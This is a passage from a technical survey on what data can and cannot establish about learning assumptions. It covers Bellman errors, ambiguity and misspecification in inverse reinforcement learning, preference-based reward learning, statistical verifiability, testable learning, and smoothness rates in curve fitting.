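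Jiang's earlier example has a single action and two equally common contexts, worth 1 and 0. The constant 0.5 is the right value function only if the modeller describes them as one context with a random reward. Even a bound that allows for misspecification depends on this choice of description. Jiang's bound for approximately realizable classes limits the loss to 2√(C(ε + misspecification error)). In the example C = 1, and with unlimited data ε = 0. With one context, the bound guarantees an average reward of 0.5, which is what the agent gets. With two contexts, the misspecification error is 0.25, so the guarantee drops to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This is below the lowest possible reward, even though the agent's loss is zero because it has only one action.

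Jiang attributes the counterexample from Sutton and Barto to the fact that Bellman errors depend on the agent-environment boundary. Natural data do not change with the boundary, so they cannot determine the errors. The same applies to V*, Q* and even the best policy. The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions, however, does not depend on the boundary. The learner can estimate it without a function class by running the policy n times, with an error proportional to 1/√n.

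The modeller could make every environment deterministic by drawing the boundary so that all of an episode's coin flips happen at the start and are part of the first state. A single draw then gives the correct Bellman error, without double sampling. However, Q* now depends on coin flips that the learner cannot see, as it does with a simulator whose saved state includes its random number generator, so the learner's class is far from realizable. In the example with the winning and losing states, the start state splits into a lucky one worth 1 and an unlucky one worth 0, and the candidate 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 really does have the smallest Bellman error available to the learner.

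### Conditions stated as averages

Jiang proposes conditions that do not depend on the boundary, because they refer to states only through the values that functions in F assign to them and through averages over data. In the one-step case, F must contain a function f* with two properties:

- For every policy that picks the highest-valued action according to some member of F, the average of f* over the states and actions that occur under the policy equals the average reward.
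- On the data, the mean squared error of every other member of F exceeds that of f* by exactly the mean squared distance between that member and f*.

If F contains the true reward function, that function has both properties, so the new conditions are weaker than realizability. The constant 0.5 also has both properties, however the modeller describes the contexts. Jiang proves that the agent then loses at most 2√(Cε) compared with the policy that follows f*, so the guarantee in the example is 0.5 under both descriptions.

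The second property is necessary because a function can have the right average and still fit badly. Suppose the true value is 0.5 in both contexts. A candidate that assigns them 1 and 0 has the right average but a mean squared error of 0.25. Least squares would pick a candidate that assigns 0.6 to both, because its error is only 0.01, even though its average is wrong.

Under these weaker conditions, the guarantee only compares the agent with the policy that follows f*, which may be much worse than the best policy under a finer description. Suppose there are two buttons, and the left one gives a reward of 1 in the first context while the right one gives a reward of 1 in the second. The constant 0.5 still satisfies both conditions, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5, although an agent that could see the context would always get 1.

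The conditions also become more demanding when there are many steps. For every function f in F, another member of F must serve as its Bellman update on average. This is the averaged counterpart of Bellman completeness, so adding a function to F can make the condition fail. The averages must also be right under every policy that combines members of F, including policies that switch rules at each step. For a class of a million functions and ten steps, there can be about 10^117 such policies.

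Each average is easy to estimate by running the policy, so Jiang considers his conditions verifiable in principle. He concedes that checking all of them is impractical and suggests testing a varied selection of policies instead. An offline learner cannot run these policies and has to rely on its data to cover them. Jiang does not propose to abandon the usual assumptions about individual states, which make proofs easier.

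Jiang concludes that the Bellman error is ill-defined for a single function but may be well-defined relative to a class that satisfies suitable conditions. Xie and Jiang use a similar idea when they compare candidates in pairs. They point to an older statistical problem in which a sample cannot show how far a single model is from an unknown distribution over a huge number of outcomes, but can help choose between two models. Data can also give lower bounds on a Bellman error through test functions.

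### Choices without rewards

The boundary matters even more when the learner has to infer a goal from behavior. In a variant of an example by Jiang, a task ends when one of two lamps lights up, and pressing the button under that lamp gives a reward of 1. The left lamp lights with probability p, which is determined by earlier actions. An expert who sees the lamps always gets 1 and has no reason to raise p. If p is at least 1/2, a learner that cannot see the lamps can do no better than press the left button, for an expected reward of p. It therefore needs to know how to raise p, but the expert's perfect demonstrations contain no information about that.

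Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Some ambiguity in the answer is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change how policies rank. Other ambiguities disappear when the learner sees optimal behavior in enough different environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies an ambiguity that further observation may not resolve, which arises because people do not always act in their own interest.

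We can represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Suppose the learner already knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict every choice. It then looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Every R belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns π. The person's choices therefore do not rule out any reward function.

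If someone eats cake every evening, for instance, at least three explanations fit:

- The person likes cake and chooses what they like.
- The person dislikes cake and reliably chooses what they dislike.
- The person does not care and eats cake out of habit.

An agent acting for this person would behave very differently depending on which explanation it accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whichever policy the agent adopts, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

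Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple hypotheses does not help here, though it is a common response to the similar no-free-lunch theorem for classification. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short additional program can turn any pair that fits the behavior into the policy π by applying the planner to the reward function, and another can turn π into the pair "no preferences, always do π". That pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The same holds for a pair in which every action the person takes has a reward of 1 and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

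Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Given any planner p and reward function R, we can reverse the sign of R and use a planner that reverses it back before applying p. The new pair produces the same behavior, and its description is longer or shorter by at most a small number of bits, c. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the prior can favor one pair by a factor of up to 2^c, or about 1,000 for c = 10. But nothing in this argument shows that it favors the right one, and no observed choice can change the ratio.

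The value of c depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it must specify how strong each bias is in every situation. They present this as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

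People often agree about what others want and when those others are acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A modeller who wants a learner to reach similar conclusions has to restrict the planners it considers. Like realizability, this restriction makes inference possible only by excluding explanations that fit the data equally well.

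### When the model of choice is wrong

The usual restriction is to assume one specific planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three most common. The optimality model assumes that the person always takes a best action. The Boltzmann model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ*(s, a)), so better actions are more likely, and increasingly so as β grows. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that the person maximizes total reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

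Skalse and Abate suppose that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the person's behavior under its assumed model, but that the person actually follows a different model. They determine when that reward function is still good enough by either of two standards. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

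The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. It meets the stronger one only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, possibly with a different β from the model's. The causal entropy model likewise gives the right ranking only if its sole mistake is the size of the bonus. The optimality model fails both standards under any misspecification.

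None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 chooses between X, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and Y, which gives a reward of 1.2 one step later. Y is then worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and a learner using the Boltzmann model with a known β can infer from the choice frequencies that Y is worth 0.08 more than X. If the learner assumes γ = 0.5, it can fit these frequencies exactly with rewards of −1.08 for X and −2 for Y, because it then values Y at 0.5 × (−2) = −1. But under the person's actual discount factor, these rewards would make Y worth −1.8 and X the better choice, which reverses the person's preference.

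Extra knowledge about the rewards can rule out such cases. For example, if the learner knows that both payments are positive, no solution reverses the preference here. Skalse and Abate note that their results require the inferred rewards to give exactly the right policies or ranking. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results.

Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), is less reassuring. It replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions, which is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order, so doubling every reward makes no difference. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. In the example of X and Y, if the learner assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, payments of −17.88 and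 −20 still fit the choices exactly and still reverse the preference. A smaller mistake in γ requires larger payments to have this effect, so it is harmless only if the learner has some limit on their size.

### Confusing means with ends

In many recent applications, people do not demonstrate a task but compare short pieces of behavior. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017. A person sees two partial trajectories and picks one. The model assumes that the probability of picking the first is

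1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the total reward in the first trajectory minus the total reward in the second. The learner then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

Suppose the only reward is a treasure at the end of a path, and a person compares a few steps towards it with a few steps away. Neither trajectory reaches the treasure, so both total rewards are zero and the model predicts that the person will pick each half the time. A real person will usually prefer the steps towards the treasure. If people choose those steps 90% of the time, the model can fit their choices only if the two totals differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. It therefore assigns rewards to states near the treasure that are useful only for reaching it. Van Roy calls this a conflation of reward and value.

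This error can do harm even though the learner only adds rewards to states that people consider promising. Van Roy gives an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, which succeeds with a small probability. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward. From the goal it returns to the common state. If the probability of leaving is 1/100 and the reward at the goal is 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

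Suppose the learner assigns 5 to the intermediate state instead of −1. Staying there then earns 5 per step in learned reward, while the full cycle earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. An agent that maximizes learned reward will therefore stay there forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. This learned reward function is roughly a mixture of 94% true reward and 6% value, and a little over 2% value would be enough to produce the same behavior. Van Roy reports a theorem by Marklund and colleagues (forthcoming, 2026) that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to this outcome if the reward at the goal is large enough and leaving the common state is sufficiently unlikely.

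The example is artificial, but Van Roy sees the same effect in an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent trained on human comparisons stopped at the top of the ladder.

In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different choice model that adds the value of each trajectory's last state to its total reward. The learner estimates both the reward and value functions from the choices. In the treasure example, it can explain the 90% by a difference of 2.2 in value and leave the rewards at zero. This removes one source of misspecification, but the new model is still an assumption about how people choose. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, other combinations of goals and choice rules would produce the same choices.

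Van Roy adds that the person and the learner may not divide the world into the same states. Someone's choice of restaurant may depend on what they ate the night before. If the learner's state leaves that out, the person seems to choose differently in identical situations, and the learner treats a consistent preference as noise.

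## What data can establish

Data can refute the realizability of a function class, even without labels for Q*, but cannot verify it. If a candidate function is wrong about states that keep turning up in the data, a large enough sample will reveal the error, and the modeller can set any limit on the chance of a false alarm. But even if a candidate is correct, no number of passed tests lets the modeller conclude that it is, with a similar limit on the chance of error. A general theorem about statistical hypotheses explains why.

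### Open and closed hypotheses

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, call a hypothesis verifiable if, for every α > 0, some method concludes that the hypothesis is true with probability at most α at every sample size when it is false, and with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows when it is true. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable.

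The hypothesis that a coin lands heads more than half the time is verifiable. For α = 5%, a suitable method from Genin and Kelly's proof accepts this hypothesis after 100 flips only if at least 76 are heads. The required share of heads falls to about 59.3% after 1,000 flips and about 53.3% after 10,000. It falls slowly enough that the chance of ever accepting the hypothesis wrongly is at most 5%. If the true probability of heads is 60%, the method will eventually accept the hypothesis and keep accepting it. The same is true at 50.1%, but it takes far more flips.

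No method can verify that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 50%, because any finite set of flips that fits 50% also fits probabilities very slightly above or below it. But if the probability is not 50%, enough flips will refute the hypothesis by producing too many heads or too many tails.

A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true of a distribution, it is also true of every distribution close enough to it. "The chance of heads is more than 50%" is open. If a coin's chance is 60%, for example, it could change by anything less than ten percentage points and the hypothesis would still be true. A hypothesis is closed if its negation is open. "The chance of heads is exactly 50%" is closed but not open. A hypothesis can be both if the modeller has already excluded some possibilities. If every coin in a box lands heads either less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, then "less than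 40%" is both open and closed.

Genin and Kelly prove that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open ones. The refutable ones are therefore the closed ones, and the decidable ones are those that are both open and closed. Two distributions are close here if they give similar probabilities to events whose boundaries have probability zero. The theorem requires independent observations and a countable list of basic events, such as intervals with rational endpoints, whose boundaries have probability zero under every distribution considered. Distributions with probability densities satisfy the second requirement, as do the usual discrete ones.

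A verifiable hypothesis must be open. If it were not, it would be true of some distribution D but false of others arbitrarily close to D. A method that verifies the hypothesis must, at some sample size, accept it with probability above α under D. At that sample size, a small change in D changes the probability of acceptance only slightly. The probability therefore also exceeds α under some distribution for which the hypothesis is false, which violates the limit on errors.

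### Where realizability falls

Genin and Kelly do not discuss realizability, but their theorem applies to it. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the labels are 0 or 1, and the class contains a single continuous function f. Realizability then means that f(x) is the average label at x for essentially every input that the data distribution produces. This is equivalent to a list of equations. For every continuous function g of the input, the average of

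g(x) · (y − f(x))

must be zero.

If f is wrong, at least one of these averages is nonzero. A small enough change in the distribution leaves that average nonzero, so f is also wrong under all sufficiently similar distributions. The distributions under which f is wrong therefore form an open set, so the claim that f is the true function is closed and refutable.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f predicts an average label of 1/2 at every input. If each label is a fair coin flip, f is right. Now suppose the label is instead the nth binary digit of the input. When n is 20, the label alternates between 0 and 1 across about a million narrow stripes. For every n, f is off by 1/2 at every input. Yet as n grows and the stripes narrow, the probability of any event such as "the input is between 0.2 and 0.3 and the label is 1" approaches its value under coin flips, here 0.05.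 A method that uses 10,000 observations will therefore accept f almost as often when the stripes are narrow enough as it does when the labels are coin flips.

The modeller can refute f in each of the striped worlds with enough data, but cannot know in advance how much is enough. If 10,000 observations have not refuted f, it may be right, or the stripes may be too narrow for the tests so far to detect.

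The example shows that a looser hypothesis would not be verifiable either. Let the misfit of f be its average squared difference from the true function. The misfit is 1/4 in every striped world and 0 in the coin-flip world, so "the misfit is below 0.1" is not open. A small misfit can be verified in two cases. If the inputs can take only a fixed, finite number of values, the stripes cannot narrow indefinitely, and a learner that keeps sampling will eventually verify that the misfit is small. If the labels have little noise, the held-out error is low, and the misfit cannot exceed that error.

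If a class is large enough, data may be unable even to refute realizability. A finite class is closed, since the modeller can refute its members one by one. The class of all polynomials is not closed, because polynomials can approximate a function with a sudden jump as closely as desired. If the true function has such a jump, the assumption that some polynomial is exactly right is false, but no test can expose this because the true function is arbitrarily close to functions for which the assumption holds.

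Data can still meet a weaker standard, verifiability in the limit. Genin and Kelly say a hypothesis meets it if a method settles on the hypothesis exactly when it is true, with no bound on the chance of error along the way. They show that every countable union of closed hypotheses meets this standard. The class of all polynomials is such a union, made up of the classes with degree and coefficients up to 1, up to 2, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* illustrates success in the limit with an ornithologist who assumes that all ravens are black until seeing one that isn't. If all ravens are black, the ornithologist is right from the start but may never be certain of it.

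Results that use different standards can seem to contradict each other. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that a sample can support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a density has at least three peaks. Two-sided claims, which also set an upper limit on the number of peaks, are generally impossible, so a sample cannot confirm that there is only one peak. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) showed that the hypothesis of a single peak is still testable under a definition that only requires a test to reach the right answer in the long run.

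### A lower bound on misfit

The averages that must be zero also provide a way to measure how wrong f is. Let m be the true function and let g be any function of the input, which we can call a test function. Then

2E[g · (y − f)] − E[g²] = misfit − E[(g − (m − f))²].

The noise in y averages out on the left because it appears only once, multiplied by a function of the input. The last term on the right is never negative, so the left-hand side never exceeds the misfit, and it equals the misfit when g is m − f. The misfit is therefore the maximum of the left-hand side over all test functions, and any test function gives a lower bound. The modeller can estimate this bound from ordinary observations, without replicates.

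Suppose f is 1/2 everywhere, while the true probability of a label of 1 is 0.3 for inputs below 0.5 and 0.7 for inputs above. The misfit is 0.04. A test function that is −0.2 below 0.5 and 0.2 above gives exactly 0.04, and one that uses −0.1 and 0.1 gives 0.03. With the better test function and 10,000 observations not used to choose it, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of about 0.005 for 95% confidence, so the modeller can typically conclude that the misfit is at least 0.035. For a class of a million similar candidates, each with its own test function, the margin rises to about 0.012, which is still small enough to refute them all if each has a misfit of 0.04.

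Now suppose the probabilities alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 over the four quarters of the interval. The misfit is still 0.04, but a test function that distinguishes only the two halves gives a bound of zero at best. Because a restricted set of test functions can fail to detect any of the misfit, a bound near zero is not evidence that the misfit is small.

Even when every test function is allowed, the modeller must still find a good one from data. In the fixed-label lottery, she could memorize the results of 10,000 plays and set g to the right value for those codes and to zero for all others. On new plays, this gives a lower bound of 0.0000000025 on the misfit, which is actually 0.25. If she evaluated g on the memorized plays instead, she would get 0.25 in both worlds and mistake the coin flips for misfit.

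The same formula works for the Bellman error. For a fixed policy, let δ be the reward plus the discounted value that the candidate assigns to the next state, minus the value it assigns to the present one. The expected value of δ in a given state is the Bellman error there, apart from its sign. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* shows, following Dai and colleagues (2017), that

mean squared Bellman error = the maximum over test functions h of 2E[h · δ] − E[h²].

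A single next state per tuple is enough to evaluate each h because δ is not squared. In the earlier example with a winning and a losing state, test functions that can take a separate value in each of the three states give 0 for the true value function and 0.031 for the other candidate, which are the correct Bellman errors. The one-sample error ranked the two functions in the wrong order.

If the test functions come from the learner's own linear class, the maximum is the projected Bellman error. A richer set can detect more, but not differences between states that the learner cannot tell apart, such as B1 and B2 in Sutton and Barto's second process.

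A large Bellman error also implies an error in the values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if C is the largest Bellman error over all states and actions, the largest value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and C = 0.01, this range runs from 0.005 to 1. A lower bound on C therefore gives a lower bound on the largest value error. To use the upper bound, the modeller would need to know that the Bellman error is small everywhere, including in states missing from the data.

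### Whether a dataset fits the class

"Realizable" sometimes describes a dataset instead of the world. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023), in *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, call a dataset realizable by a class if some member of the class fits every example in it. With enough computing time, a modeller can check this for a finite class by trying every member, but the result applies only to the recorded examples. Any three returns from different cells of the corridor fit some parabola, so the class of all parabolas always passes the check on such data.

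Property testing draws conclusions about inputs beyond the recorded examples. The tester can request the noiseless label of any input. It must accept if the true function is in the class, and reject if every member of the class disagrees with the true function on more than a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by their probability under the input distribution. For functions in between, it may do either. Acceptance therefore shows at most that some member of the class is nearly right on inputs drawn from that distribution.

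Even this can take many queries without assumptions about the distribution. A function of n yes-or-no features is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the output from 1 to 0. When all inputs are equally likely, on the order of √n queries are enough to test for monotonicity, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the distribution is unknown and arbitrary, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with n. Checking that the distribution is uniform would also take exponentially many samples.

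Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, let the tester abstain, but only if the distribution violates the assumption. Whatever the distribution, the tester must almost never give a wrong answer. Allowing it to abstain can greatly reduce the number of examples or queries it needs. For conjunctions, which output 1 when particular features have the required values, about log n random examples are enough, compared with nearly n for a tester that must always answer. The reduction is smaller for monotone functions, where the number of queries still grows faster than any power of n. A companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), calls algorithms that check their own assumptions in this way "self-certifying".

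These tests can certify that a class is nearly right because the labels are noise-free. If a candidate's prediction differs from a label, the prediction is wrong, whereas in the lottery the difference could always be the result of a coin flip.

### Certifying the output of a learner

The idea of letting an algorithm reject its data came from learning theory. Many fast learning algorithms have an agnostic guarantee only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the normal distribution. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) pairs such a learner with a tester. The tester must usually accept when the inputs satisfy the assumption. There must also be only a small probability that the tester accepts and the learner's output is more than ε worse than the best member of the class.

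The tester does not have to verify the assumption itself, which may be impossible. For example, no finite sample can show that inputs are close to normally distributed in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. For halfspaces, which label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks only whether the averages of products of a few coordinates are close to those of a normal distribution. They prove that this is enough for their learner to work. For a fixed ε, the tester and learner together run in time polynomial in the number of coordinates.

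For other classes, testing makes learning far slower. When the inputs are normally distributed, a known algorithm learns convex sets in n dimensions in time roughly n^√n for fixed ε, but any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n. To prove the exponential bound, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan replace the normal distribution with a huge finite list of points drawn from it. A tester that sees a much smaller sample cannot detect the replacement. They then show that, for most of these points, a convex set can include or exclude each one at random, so the labels of the points seen so far hardly help to predict the rest.

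A certificate of this kind makes the error on new data easier to interpret. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner with ε = 0.01 whose output is wrong on 25% of new examples. The class may contain a nearly perfect function that the learner missed because its assumption about the inputs was false, or every function in the class may be wrong at least 24% of the time. If the tester accepts, the modeller can rule out the first explanation, apart from a small chance of error. She still does not know whether the 24% is due to noise or to a class that excludes the true function.

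*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to assumptions about noise. When the test accepts, the learner also certifies that its output is optimal. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, this is possible in polynomial time if each label flips with a probability below 1/2 that may depend on the input. If the labels are fair coin flips, learning is trivial because every prediction is equally good, but certifying that no halfspace does better takes longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The certificate concerns the output, and data that violate the noise assumption may also pass the test.

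### Ranking candidates

A modeller may only want to choose among several trained value functions. If returns from the policy in question are available, the differences between the candidates' held-out errors show which is closest to the truth. If only tuples are available, the test functions above and the pairwise comparisons in Xie and Jiang's tournament can help.

One candidate will rank first even if all of them are poor. In the earlier example with held-out errors of 0.30 and 0.27, the better candidate could be exactly right or have a misfit of 0.27, depending on how much of its error is noise.

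The class F also affects how reliable rankings based on tuples are. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates each candidate's squared Bellman error from data, and its analysis uses two constants. The first is a threshold that the estimate must stay below for the best approximation in F to each policy's value function. The second is a bound on the true Bellman error of every candidate whose estimate is below that threshold. The method can discard the best candidate if the threshold is too low for the class, and it can keep a bad one if the bound is large. A guarantee with small constants therefore relies on assumptions about the class and cannot independently check it.

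### Running the policy

If the modeller can run the learned policy, she can estimate its expected return without a value function. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average of 10,000 independent runs is within 0.014 of the expected return with 95% confidence. This holds for any number of states, whether or not the policy came from a realizable class.

The modeller does need a limit on the possible returns. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) cites a theorem by Bahadur and Savage that no method can give bounded confidence intervals for a mean that are valid for every distribution. For example, if one run in 100,000 ends in a loss of a million, the expected return is lower by 10, but there is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 runs includes such a loss. In many environments, known limits on the rewards rule out losses this large.

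The measured return does not show how much better another policy might be. An agent that presses the buttons of the 50-step lock at random will almost certainly earn 0 in all 10,000 runs. It would get the same results from a broken lock that no sequence opens, where 0 is the best possible return.

A good return does not show that the value function is right either, since even the straight line fitted in the corridor leads the agent directly to the exit. Measuring the return can still refute a candidate f, because if f is Q*, a policy that follows f must earn, on average, exactly the value that f predicts at the start. From cell 20 the line predicts about −0.90 but the return is 0.12, so a single run in this deterministic corridor refutes it.

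All this requires access to the environment. Jia and colleagues show that estimating a policy's value from offline data is intractable in general without a realizable function class, even if the data have good coverage and consist of complete trajectories. An existing method can estimate the value to accuracy ε without one, using on the order of 2^H/ε² trajectories of H steps, which is about 10^19 trajectories for H = 50 and ε = 0.01. A hospital that cannot try out a treatment policy, and so cannot measure its value directly, therefore has to rely on an assumption about the value function.

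### Testing the learning algorithm

Measuring one learned policy does not show that the algorithm would produce a good policy from another dataset. Luo and Barber (2024) draw the same distinction for supervised learning in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. They distinguish how well a particular fitted model predicts, which can be measured on held-out data, from how well an algorithm predicts on average when it trains on n random examples.

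They consider tests that can run the algorithm as often as they like on any data, real or simulated, but cannot examine its code. The test has N examples and should certify that the algorithm's expected error is below a threshold τ. Whatever the algorithm and the data distribution, it may certify an algorithm wrongly with probability at most α. For errors between 0 and 1, an algorithm with expected error R then receives its certificate with probability at most about

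α · (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n),

where R_max is the largest expected error that any prediction function could have. The result requires infinitely many possible inputs or labels.

Suppose the algorithm always learns a perfect classifier, so that R = 0, and that R_max = 1. With α = 5% and N = n, the chance of certifying that its error is below 50% is at most about 10%. For a threshold of 10%, the limit is about 5.6% when N = n, 14% when N = 10n and 41% when N = 20n. The formula allows certain success only when N reaches about 28n. Cross-validation and simulated data cannot get around this limit. A simple test that splits the data into batches, trains on each and checks one prediction per batch comes close to the limit when each error is either 0 or 1. If errors have no upper bound, no test of this kind can do better than certifying at random with probability α.

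A limited sample cannot rule out bad cases that it does not contain. An algorithm may learn well from nearly all training sets but fail whenever a certain rare example is present. If the N available examples do not include that example, the test cannot detect the failure.

Luo and Barber show that the same limit applies even if we assume the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes its predictions. The exception is an algorithm so stable that nearly all training sets lead to equally accurate models, in which case testing one fitted model is enough. They also cite a 2023 result by Kim and Barber that a test of this kind has similarly limited power to establish that an algorithm is stable.

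## How a smoothness assumption in curve fitting differs

People often fit a smooth curve to scattered points without choosing a formula, assuming only that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Like realizability, this assumption is a claim about unseen inputs that a sample cannot confirm, even though it doesn't require any particular form to be right.

### Averaging over neighbors

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

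|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

The constant L limits how steep the function can be. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Cai, 2012) uses a more general condition with |x − y|^β on the right, where 0 < β ≤ 1. Functions that meet it are Hölder continuous with exponent β, and β = 1 gives the Lipschitz case. A smaller β allows rougher functions. With L = 1, outputs at inputs 0.01 apart can differ by at most 0.01 if β = 1 and by at most 0.1 if β = 1/2. Statisticians extend the scale beyond β = 1 by limiting derivatives. At β = 2, for example, they limit how fast the slope changes.

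Strictly speaking, a smoothness assumption is a realizability assumption, because it places the true function in the class of all functions that satisfy the inequality. That class is far larger than any in the corridor examples, and its members have no common formula.

A local average uses the assumption directly. To estimate f(x), the learner averages the labels it has observed within a distance h of x. The true values in this window differ from f(x) by at most Lh, so their average does too. Averaging m labels also reduces the variance of the noise from σ² to σ²/m. If n inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the window contains about 2hn of them, and the expected squared error is at most

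L²h² + σ²/(2hn).

As the window widens, the first term grows and the second shrinks. With L = 1, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 observations, the bound is 0.041 for h = 0.2 and 0.025 for h = 0.005. The best h is 0.04, which gives 0.0047. With a million observations, the best h is 0.004, and the bound falls to 0.000047.

### How far an observation reaches

In the corridor, the value falls by at most 0.1 from one cell to the next. Suppose a modeller knows this limit and that every value lies between 0 and 1, but does not know the form 0.9^k. The data are the exact returns from cells 0, 1 and 2. Because the return from cell 2 is 0.81, the value at any later cell k must be within 0.1 × (k − 2) of 0.81. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the same constraint with a function confined between two lines of opposite slope.

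| Cell | True value | Range under the slope limit | Value under c × 0.9^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.729 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0 to 1 | 0.122 |

The slope limit rules out no values from cell 11 on. This modeller needs returns from seven cells, one in every three, to determine the values of all 21 cells (0 to 20) to within 0.1, whereas the modeller with the one-parameter class needs only one return.

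The difference grows with the number of coordinates. Suppose each input has 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the output changes by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. Having an observation within 0.1 of every input requires at least 5^20, or about 10^14, observations. A linear function of the same 20 coordinates has 21 free parameters, so 21 suitable noise-free observations determine it everywhere.

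The slope limit constrains values at distant cells less, so it causes smaller errors there when it is false. With a locked door between cells 9 and 10, the value drops from 0.387 to 0 in one step, which violates the limit. The true value at cell 10 is 0.01 outside the range in the table, and the true values from cell 11 on lie inside it. The one-parameter class still gives 0.349 at cell 10, where the true value is 0.

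### The price in data

Statisticians compare the difficulty of classes by their minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a class. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) restates a result that Stone proved in 1982. For functions of d coordinates with smoothness β, the minimax squared error falls in proportion to

n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

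The exponent follows from the error bound for the local average. In d dimensions, the window contains a number of observations proportional to n·h^d, so the two terms of the bound are proportional to h^(2β) and 1/(n·h^d). They balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2β + d)), which makes the error proportional to h^(2β), or n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

No other method can achieve a better rate over the whole class. To see why, suppose we divide the space into cubes of side h and add a small bump to the function in each cube, pointing up or down at random. The smoothness limit allows bumps about L·h^β high. If h is small enough, the noise in the few labels from each cube hides the direction of its bump, so every method gets many of the directions wrong. The largest h at which this happens is again proportional to n^(−1/(2β + d)).

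For a functional form with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error usually falls in proportion to 1/n. The table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to reduce the squared error tenfold.

| Assumption | 1 coordinate | 5 coordinates | 20 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parametric form | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Limit on how fast the slope changes (β = 2) | 18 | 180 | 10^6 |
| Lipschitz (β = 1) | 32 | 3,200 | 10^11 |
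| Hölder with β = 1/2 | 100 | 10^6 | 10^21 |

A local average does not achieve the rates in the second row. According to *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), averaging over nearest neighbors is optimal for rougher classes of functions but too crude when the function has several derivatives. Fitting a polynomial within each window, instead of a constant, achieves the optimal rate.

The growth in the data needed as the number of coordinates rises is called the curse of dimensionality. Because the rates are optimal, a learner can avoid the curse only with further assumptions. For example, if the function is assumed to be a sum of 20 functions of one coordinate each, the error of the estimate can fall at the one-dimensional rate, so a tenfold reduction takes 32 times the data instead of 10^11 times. Another option is the single-index model, which assumes that the function depends only on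 one weighted sum of the coordinates. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) notes that the error of an estimate falls at the parametric rate, n^(−1/2) regardless of dimension, only under parametric assumptions or sufficiently low-dimensional structure.

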